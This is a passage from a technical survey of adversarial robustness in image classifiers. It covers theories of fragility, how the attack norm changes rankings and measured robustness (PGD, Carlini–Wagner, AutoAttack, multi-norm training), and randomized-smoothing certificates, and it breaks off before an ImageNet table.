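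A linear network that outputs exactly z_d must ignore the other signs, so its weights must be perpendicular to a₁ through a_(d−1). Those vectors span every direction except one, so the network can use only the part of a_d that lies along the remaining direction. This part behaves like a single coordinate of a random vector. Its length is typically about 1, while that of the whole a_d is about √d. Cancelling that small part is enough to reach the boundary, so the network has about 1/√d of the best possible robustness. For an input with 3,072 values, that is about 2%.

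The theorem is about ℓ2, but the gap is at least as large in order of magnitude in ℓ∞. An attack spread over all d values needs to change each by only about 1/√d, whereas two inputs with different labels always differ by at least some fixed amount in at least one value.

In experiments with d = 12, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden units and scaled up every vector except the last. In 20 of 50 runs, the network classified all the training inputs correctly, and in 18 of those 20 it also learned weights close to the predicted direction. The average robustness in these 18 runs, relative to the length of a_d, was 0.36, compared with the theory's prediction of 0.33.

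The theorem compares a linear network with a classifier that searches 2^d stored inputs, so much of the gap may come from restricting the network to linear functions. For non-linear networks, the group gives a simpler argument. Let θ be the angle between the gradient of the score difference and the straight line to the nearest image of another class. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, an attacker who follows it needs to move only about cos θ times the length of that line. This argument is similar to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, and it does not explain why training should produce large angles. The conference version, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (2026), reports that the theory also matches networks trained on ImageNet.

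### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from everything a network would accept as a member of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{x in [0, 1]^d : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to c. They argue that these sets have far more dimensions than the images that people recognise as the class, and so fill so much of the space that every image is close to all of them.

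Salvatore and colleagues sample the set by starting from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of c, clip the values to the allowed range after each step, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They estimate the set's dimension from up to a million such samples, mainly with the participation ratio, which Mehouachi and Jabari used to count the gradient entries that matter. Applied to the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary appreciably. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

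| Images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, both measures fell as ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose. The squared ℓ2 distance from the starting noise to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600 as the dimension fell. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

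The figure of 3,060 has a simpler explanation. A million images of pure noise, with no gradient steps at all, would have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063

An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, so the samples are still almost entirely noise when the search stops. The same calculation gives a dimension of about 131,000 for a million noise images at ImageNet size, and Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The set of images it accepted had about the same dimension for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom". This is what one would expect if most of the variation came from the starting noise.

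Starting from other images could give a very different dimension. Single-colour images have three degrees of freedom, so the same gradient procedure, started from them without added randomness, would reach a set of at most about three dimensions. Neither result would be the dimension of the whole accepted set. Because a network's scores vary continuously, the accepted set has some volume unless it is empty, as do the wrong regions that Szegedy and colleagues called "pockets". A non-empty accepted set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. A set can have full dimension and very little volume, so the dimension alone does not show that the network accepts exponentially more images than people do.

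The comparison with people has the same problem. The low dimension estimates cover only the photographs in a dataset, but a person would also recognise a cat in a photograph with slight noise added to every pixel. The set of images that people accept as cats therefore also has full dimension.

The correlation across the 18 networks survives these objections, but it may have little to do with dimension. A robust network's output is hard to change, so the search has to alter the noise a lot before it reaches 0.9. In the most robust networks, the squared length of the change is about 600, compared with a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256 in the original noise. The samples then reflect the patterns the network responds to more than their random start, and their participation ratio falls. Robustness, distance and dimension would therefore be correlated even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

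The threshold adds to this effect, because when robust networks classify a photograph correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. Many real photographs of cats must therefore lie outside a robust network's accepted set for "cat".

The two measurements also use different norms: the robust accuracies are for ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, but the distances are in ℓ2. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, which is 14 times the distance to a corner of the 8/255 cube. Yet attacks inside that cube make a network with 71% robust accuracy misclassify 29% of test images, because an attacker only needs to make some wrong label the most probable. That takes a much smaller change than making one chosen label 90% probable. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from photographs were closely correlated with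 distances from noise and only slightly smaller, but they measured those in ℓ2 too.

Their geometric model doesn't produce small perturbations either. It treats the accepted set as a k-dimensional ellipsoid, and the expected squared distance from a random point to the set contains the term (d − k)/6, which shrinks as k grows. But even for a full-dimensional ellipsoid with about the volume they estimate for an ordinary network's set, the squared distance is about 50. This corresponds to a distance of about 7, compared with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

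The samples themselves may be the more useful result. In one of the most robust networks, searches from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The samples for these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. In most other cases, the samples still looked like noise. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its accepted sets, so it remains untested whether doing so would make a network more robust.

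## How does the norm change which attacks succeed and which defences look strong?

Which of two defences is more robust can depend on the norm, as an example with two linear classifiers shows. Both take inputs with 100 values and have weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1. Classifier A puts all its weight on one value and gives a certain input a score of 1. Classifier B gives every value a weight of 0.1 and gives the same input a score of 2. An input's distance to the decision boundary is its score divided by the dual norm of the weights. For ℓ1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

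| Classifier | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one value | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| B, all 100 values | 2 / 1 = 2 | 2 / 10 = 0.2 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |

B is twice as robust as A in ℓ2 but five times less robust in ℓ∞. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can fool only A, while one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can fool only B. B is less robust in ℓ∞ because it uses all 100 values, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by the full budget at once.

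Nobody can compute these distances exactly for a large deep network, so researchers estimate them by attacking the network. An attack that works well for one norm may work poorly for another.

### Projected gradient descent

Each round of projected gradient descent (PGD) consists of a small gradient step and a projection, which replaces a perturbation that has outgrown the budget with the nearest one that fits. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image and α the step size. In ℓ∞ the two operations are:

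δ ← δ + α · sign(g), then cut every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε

In ℓ2 they are:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, then multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ if δ is longer than ε

Each step has the shape of the best attack on a linear function in that norm. The projection also depends on the norm. Suppose the attack has changed two pixel values by 0.3 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.35. The ℓ∞ projection leaves the first change alone and cuts the second to 0.35. In ℓ2 the perturbation has length 0.5, so the projection multiplies both changes by 0.7, reducing them to 0.21 and 0.28. Once an ℓ2 attack has used its whole budget, a larger change to one pixel therefore shrinks the changes to all the others.

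The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. In ℓ∞ this is simple, because the norm already limits each value separately. In ℓ2, clipping shortens the perturbation, so the attack may leave part of its budget unused.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical ℓ∞ attack against small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The attack starts from a random point in the cube of allowed perturbations and takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which is enough to cross the cube more than twice. Durgule ran it from three starting points and counted an image as robust only if all three runs failed. During the attacks, the loss and the gradient's direction changed similarly on adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better.

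### Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation

PGD tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did, so one run per image is enough to estimate robust accuracy at every budget.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed three such attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Earlier researchers had used all three norms, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which was best, since none matches human perception perfectly. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

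‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest score of any other label − score of t, 0)

The second term falls to zero once t has the highest score, and from then on the attack only shortens the perturbation. An outer search finds a small c that still produces the wrong label.

The same formula works badly in ℓ∞. The norm ‖δ‖∞ depends only on the largest change, so following its gradient does not reduce the second-largest, which may be almost as big. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold step by step. The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, has no useful gradient, so they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixels that contributed least and leaving them out of the next run.

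They tested the new attacks on defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. It trains a network whose scores are divided by a constant before they become probabilities. Those probabilities then serve as labels for training a second network in the same way, but the division is omitted when the second network is used. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. Omitting the division makes the scores very large, so the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, as it can after very long training. The earlier attacks relied on that gradient, so they failed even though adversarial examples were still close by. The new attacks used the gradient of the scores themselves, which was still useful.

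### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Measured robust accuracy can be high because the network is robust or because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. These two cases are especially easy to confuse when researchers test a defence in a norm it was not built for, because the defence may be robust in one norm but only block gradients in another.

Suppose an MNIST network begins by rounding every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't move a black pixel across the threshold, so the network's ℓ∞ robustness is real. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can move (2/0.5)² = 16 black pixels to the threshold, and a slightly larger budget pushes them over it. But rounding has zero gradient on both sides of the threshold, so PGD has no information about which pixels to change. The network would appear perfectly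 robust to ℓ2 attacks, even though changing 16 well-chosen pixels might fool it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that blocked gradients also interfered with adversarial training against several norms on MNIST.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the usual safeguard. It runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

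- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and continuing from the best point so far
- the same attack on a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, as in distillation
- a minimum-norm attack called FAB
- Square, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, without using gradients

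In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues attacked the network from Carmon and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 92% before the attack. Ordinary PGD reduced it to 58%, the first attack in AutoAttack reduced it to 54%, and the second reduced it to 52%. Croce and colleagues report that, across the literature, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies it was used to check.

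RobustBench, the public ranking, tests defences with AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude defences whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness and those that run an optimisation loop for each image, because these features often hinder attacks without adding much robustness. AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some accepted defences. On RobustBench's ℓ∞ list for CIFAR-10, a network called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack and 73.10% against an attack adapted to it. A network with a differential-equation layer fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with examples made for the network it was built from. Four other published defences on the list have a robust accuracy below 2%.

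Some norms are also tested with fewer attacks than others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, tests ten networks with three attacks in ℓ∞, two in ℓ2 and one in ℓ1. A network therefore looks strong in ℓ1 if just one attack fails against it.

### The best scores in each norm

In spring 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in ℓ∞, from Bartoldson and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The top ℓ2 network, from Wang and colleagues, had 84.97%. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported higher figures against AutoAttack in both norms. They trained a vision transformer, mostly on generated images, for up to 10,000 passes through the data.

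| CIFAR-10 network | Threat model | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of RobustBench | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Top of RobustBench | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% |

The ℓ2 scores are about 11 points higher, but this does not mean that ℓ2 robustness is easier to achieve. Each score measures robustness to a different set of perturbations, and neither set contains the other. Researchers also chose the two budgets separately, and a larger ℓ2 budget would lower the same network's ℓ2 score.

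The comparison between norms depends heavily on the budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Every network did worse in ℓ2, with robust accuracies of 27% to 54% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 1% to 31% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks did better in ℓ2. The ℓ2 budget is about half the distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ cube to a corner on ImageNet, but less than a third of it on CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of the reversal.

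The same problem affects estimates of how much accuracy is lost in making a network robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images, and the ℓ2 networks 3.5 points. Bunzel attributes the smaller loss in ℓ2 to a weaker threat. The difference may owe more to which networks are on the lists, since the lists have 98 networks for ℓ∞ and only 20 for ℓ2. The ten most robust networks in each norm have almost the same average accuracy on unaltered images, 93.65% in ℓ∞ and 93.80% in ℓ2.

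Bunzel also gives the best ℓ2 robust accuracy as 87.28%, which is the raw AutoAttack score for a version of MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues rank that version second, behind the network with 84.97%.

### Thirty defences under four norms

Most rankings use one budget in one norm. Scionis and colleagues instead measured how accuracy falls as the budget grows in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, for 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks. They combined seven minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest successful perturbation found for each of 1,000 images. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which this perturbation is longer than ε, so one set of lengths gives the whole curve, starting from the accuracy on unaltered images at ε = 0.

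Together the attacks could use up to 12,000 queries per image, with at most 1,000 in any single run. Each query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the networks to decide how to divide the queries among the attacks, then checked the result on the other 13. At the standard budgets, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 networks in ℓ2, on 20 in ℓ1 and on 13 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ differences were mostly a few tenths of a point. But in ℓ2, one ImageNet network's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated its robustness by almost a third. The same network's ℓ∞ score hardly changed. All seven attacks need gradients, so they could still miss weaknesses in a defence that blocks gradients.

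The robust-accuracy curves of two networks can cross, so that the network that is more robust at one budget is less robust at another. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a network from Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the usual budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger budgets the order reverses, which a ranking at 0.5 alone would not show.

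Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two in ℓ∞. But they found only one pair of networks whose order reversed in ℓ∞ beyond the standard budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes must happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images still has a large influence. Some changes of rank also mean very little, because two of the best CIFAR-10 networks are within 0.1 points of each other at 8/255.

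Scionis and colleagues rank the networks by the area under each curve, which equals the average length of the shortest successful perturbation, with misclassified images counting as zero. They divide this area by the average for an imaginary defence that matches the best of the tested networks on every image. The result doesn't depend on a chosen ε, but it gives extra weight to images whose classification only a large perturbation can change. By this measure, Maini and colleagues' network is slightly ahead of Wang and colleagues' in ℓ2, at 60.4% against 59.5%, despite being 11 points behind at the usual budget of 0.5. Someone who cares only about barely visible changes might reasonably prefer the ranking at that budget.

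The rankings differ far more between norms than between budgets. The table shows where six of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks came in each norm, with 1 as the best:

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Rade | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

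A different network ranks first in each norm. The best network in ℓ∞ is in the bottom half in every other norm, and the best in ℓ0 is third from last in the other three. Rankings are more consistent across norms on ImageNet, where three networks from Singh and colleagues are among the top four in all four norms, but that comparison includes only networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

### Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

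A network can rank poorly and still be robust, because the networks above it may be even more robust. The robust accuracies that Scionis and colleagues measured are more informative than the ranks. The next table groups the CIFAR-10 networks by the attacks they trained against, leaving out one ℓ∞ network that scored zero in all three columns.

| Trained against | Networks | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
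|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 11 | 4–15% | 58–70% | 51–68% |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 27–44% | 70–77% | 30–44% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 1 | 40% | 59% | 36% |
| ℓ0 | 2 | 0% | 1–7% | 0% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks carries over well to ℓ2 at these budgets but badly to ℓ1. Training against ℓ2 attacks gives moderate robustness in both of the other norms. The groups differ in size, design and training data, but the two networks from Rade and colleagues are both ResNet-18s, so comparing them is fairer. The one trained against ℓ2 attacks is 12 points better in ℓ2, 13 points worse in ℓ∞ and 39 points better in ℓ1 (43.6% compared with 4.4%) than the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

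Classifiers A and B suggest why. Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours classifiers like A that rely heavily on a few values, and an ℓ1 attacker can concentrate its whole budget on those values. Training against ℓ1 attacks penalises the largest weight, which favours classifiers like B. Training against ℓ2 attacks falls between the two. Deep networks are not linear, but their results follow the same order.

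The training norm is not the only influence on a network's robustness in other norms. Two ImageNet networks, one from Chen and colleagues and one from Debenedetti and colleagues, were both trained against ℓ∞ attacks and have nearly the same ℓ∞ robust accuracy at 4/255 (45.3% and 46.1%). Their robust accuracies are 4.8% and 25.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, and 8.1% and 36.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 40. Robust accuracy in ℓ∞ is therefore a poor guide to robustness in another norm, even among networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

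Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types, including distortions that no simple norm describes. Robustness to one type did not always transfer to another, and sometimes reduced robustness to the other type. Whether robustness seemed to transfer also depended on perturbation size, so they recommended testing a wide range of sizes, a recommendation the crossing curves support.

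Training against ℓ∞ attacks can also reduce accuracy on images altered by something other than an attack, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does improve accuracy averaged over many kinds of corruption.

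### A case where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no network can be robust in every norm. They used the artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable value, x₁, and many weak values with means of ηy. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the weak values' means, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₁.

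Take inputs with the label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker change them. Now x₁ is +1 in 95% of cases, and the weak values have a mean of −η. Next take inputs with the label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker change those. Flipping x₁ makes it +1 in 95% of cases, and the weak values have a mean of −η, as they did before the attack. The two groups of attacked inputs look exactly alike but have opposite labels, so whatever a classifier gains on one it loses on the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. For every classifier, therefore,

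robust accuracy in ℓ∞ + robust accuracy in ℓ1 ≤ 100%

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 already reaches this limit, with 50% in each norm.

The published theorem covers ℓ∞ paired with ℓ1, and a related one covers ℓ∞ paired with small rotations and shifts of an image. Neither covers ℓ∞ paired with ℓ2, but the first theorem's proof also works for that pair if the ℓ2 budget is 2, because flipping x₁ has an ℓ2 norm of 2.

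The theorem shows that such a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that one exists for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh looked for evidence by training networks against several norms together. On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was right only about half the time when the attacker could use any of the three. Blocked gradients during training caused much of this failure, so the result doesn't measure an unavoidable trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh also tried attacks that split the allowed perturbation between two norms, and these lowered accuracy further. Against a linear classifier, such a mixture is never stronger than the better of the two pure attacks, so the further drop occurs because the networks are nonlinear.

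### Training for several norms at once

Union accuracy is the usual measure for networks meant to resist attacks in several norms. It is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every attack in every norm tested, so it can't exceed the network's accuracy in any single norm.

Maini and colleagues (2020) trained against an attack that computes an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ step at each iteration and keeps whichever raises the loss most. They reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, the network had only 36% accuracy in ℓ∞ alone, at 8/255. That budget is 5% larger than 0.03, too little to explain a drop of 11 points, so the original attacks were probably too weak. The later network from Jiang and colleagues, trained only against ℓ1 attacks, did better in ℓ1 and ℓ2 and equally well in ℓ∞.

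Croce and Hein (2022) reduced the work by leaving ℓ2 out of the training. The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier with weights w and score s. If it withstands ℓ∞ attacks of size ε∞ and ℓ1 attacks of size ε₁, then

s ≥ ε∞ · ‖w‖₁ and s ≥ ε₁ · ‖w‖∞

The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖₁. Multiplying the two conditions gives s² ≥ ε₁ε∞‖w‖₂², and the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore

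s / ‖w‖₂ ≥ √(ε₁ · ε∞)

For classifier B, this formula gives √(20 × 0.2) = 2, its exact ℓ2 distance. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets it gives √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61, more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ therefore implies enough ℓ2 robustness at these budgets, exactly for linear classifiers and approximately for networks that are nearly linear at this scale. This does not hold for the ImageNet budgets in Scionis and colleagues' tests, where the formula gives √(40 × 4/255) ≈ 0.79, far below the ℓ2 budget of 3.0.

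With this method, Croce and Hein turned a network that was robust in one norm into one that was robust in all three in only three passes through CIFAR-10, and they raised the best union accuracy to just over 51%. Jiang and Singh (2024) raised it to 53.3%. Their smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, had a union accuracy of 44.6% and an accuracy of 81.2% on unaltered images.

An ordinary ResNet-18 labels 93.02% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, according to Bunzel, so making Jiang and Singh's network robust in three norms lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. Part of that drop comes with any adversarial training. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports the accuracy of two networks with the same 18-layer design on the 10,000 unaltered test images. The network trained only against ℓ1 attacks gets 87.1% right, and Maini and colleagues' network,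 trained against three norms, gets 81.7%. The extra norms may account for most of this 5-point difference, although the two networks also differ in training method.

Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks that lie along a path between trained networks, and chooses among them based on the input. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for Maini and colleagues' method. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the figures are 39.7% and 35.8%. The new method classifies 73.6% of the unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and a little over half of those remain correctly classified under attacks in all three norms.

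*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's method and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first set is 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Here the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ cube, so only the ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests affect union accuracy. The second set, with 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2, is a harder test because neither the cube nor the ball contains the other.

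## What does an ℓ2 certificate guarantee?

A certificate is a proof, for one network and one image, that no perturbation shorter than a stated length, called the certified radius, changes the predicted label. Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is therefore a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, whereas an attack can give only an upper bound.

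An exact certification method determines whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. A conservative one may fail to certify an image that is safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact methods had not scaled to networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and that conservative methods that trace a perturbation through the layers had not worked on ImageNet. Their method, randomized smoothing, uses only the network's outputs.

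### A majority vote over noisy copies

Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g makes many noisy copies of an image x, runs f on each, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

Each noisy copy of x has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Suppose there are only two labels, "pig" and "airliner", and f labels a share p > ½ of the noisy copies "pig". An attacker who changes x to x + δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The attack works if f labels at least half of the shifted copies "airliner".

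How far the cloud has to move depends on where f makes its errors. Nobody knows that, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement that is consistent with p:

1. A share 1 − p of the original cloud gets the label "airliner". These errors do the most damage at points that are rare in the original cloud and common in the shifted one.
2. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
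3. The worst arrangement therefore puts all the errors on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, makes this step rigorous.) Since a share p of the original cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. After the shift, a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the cloud is still on the near side. This share exceeds ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

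The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.163. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the share of votes for "pig" from 99% to 90.8%, one of length 1.0 lowers it to 62.8%, and one of length 1.163 lowers it to 50%, where the vote may be tied.

With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the share of votes for the runner-up. Since q can't exceed 1 − p, the two-class formula still gives a valid radius. Cohen and colleagues use it because the remaining votes tend to go to the runner-up.

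Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but they had to assume that the network's boundary was flat. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for every f. However, it applies only to g, and the original network f may still misclassify an image that differs from x by one grey level.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with the flat boundary in step 3 would fail just beyond R. A smoothed classifier can still be robust far beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which f is wrong only inside a band that is centred on the image and contains slightly under half of the noisy copies. Moving the image cannot increase the share of errors, so g never changes its answer. But p is barely above ½, so the certified radius is close to zero.

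### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and then 100,000 new ones to count how often f returns it. From that count they calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, which they put into the formula. If the limit is not above ½, the procedure abstains. In the example, 99,000 votes for "pig" out of 100,000 would give a lower limit of about 0.989, which reduces the radius from 1.163 to about 1.145.

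Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

### A radius with no dimension in it

The input dimension, d, does not appear in R = σΦ⁻¹(p), because only the noise in the direction of δ matters, as in Ford and colleagues' formula. This makes smoothing look immune to high dimension. But a fixed ℓ2 radius, like a fixed ℓ2 budget, allows less change per pixel value in larger images. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 guarantees only

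0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013 ≈ 0.33/255

if every pixel value may change. The same radius allows much larger changes to a few values:

| Pixel values changed, out of 150,528 | Largest equal change to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 127 grey levels |
| 10 | 40 grey levels |
| 100 | 13 grey levels |
| 1,000 | 4 grey levels |
| 16,256 | 1 grey level |
| All | 0.33 grey levels |

Changing every value in the image by one grey level produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.52, three times the radius. A change of roughly that size was enough to fool GoogLeNet on Goodfellow and colleagues' panda image.

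Cohen and colleagues anticipated the worry about dimension and replied that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that first shrinks an image to half its width and height can therefore use twice the σ with the same p, which doubles its certified radius. The argument is correct, but doubling an image's width and height also doubles √d, so the guaranteed average change per pixel value stays the same. For this reason, certified accuracies at the same radius are not comparable across datasets with different image sizes. A radius of 0.5 on ImageNet allows the same average change per pixel value as a radius of 0.07 on CIFAR-10.

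### Certified accuracy since 2019

A useful certificate needs a base classifier that labels noisy images well. Lecuyer and colleagues, who introduced the technique with a looser proof, certified 16% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs and reached 49%. Better training and ensembles of networks raised this to 57% by 2022.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, then reached 71.1% certified accuracy without training any new models. They put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. For a given σ, they chose the diffusion step with the matching noise level, removed the noise in a single pass and classified the result. Salman and colleagues had tried the same arrangement in 2020 with purpose-built denoisers and certified 33%.

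Part of the improvement seems to come from training the denoiser on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.5, a standard classifier had 60.1% accuracy on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% on images cleaned by an ordinary diffusion model, which is trained on many levels. Denoising in many small random steps, as image generators usually do, gave sharper images but lower accuracy, because the model added details that were not in the original.

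Under heavy noise even a single pass can introduce features of the wrong class, and Carlini and colleagues did worse than earlier methods at a radius of 3. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed this by searching for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and fine-tuning the classifier on the results. The ImageNet figures, with Horváth and colleagues' ensembles for comparison, are:

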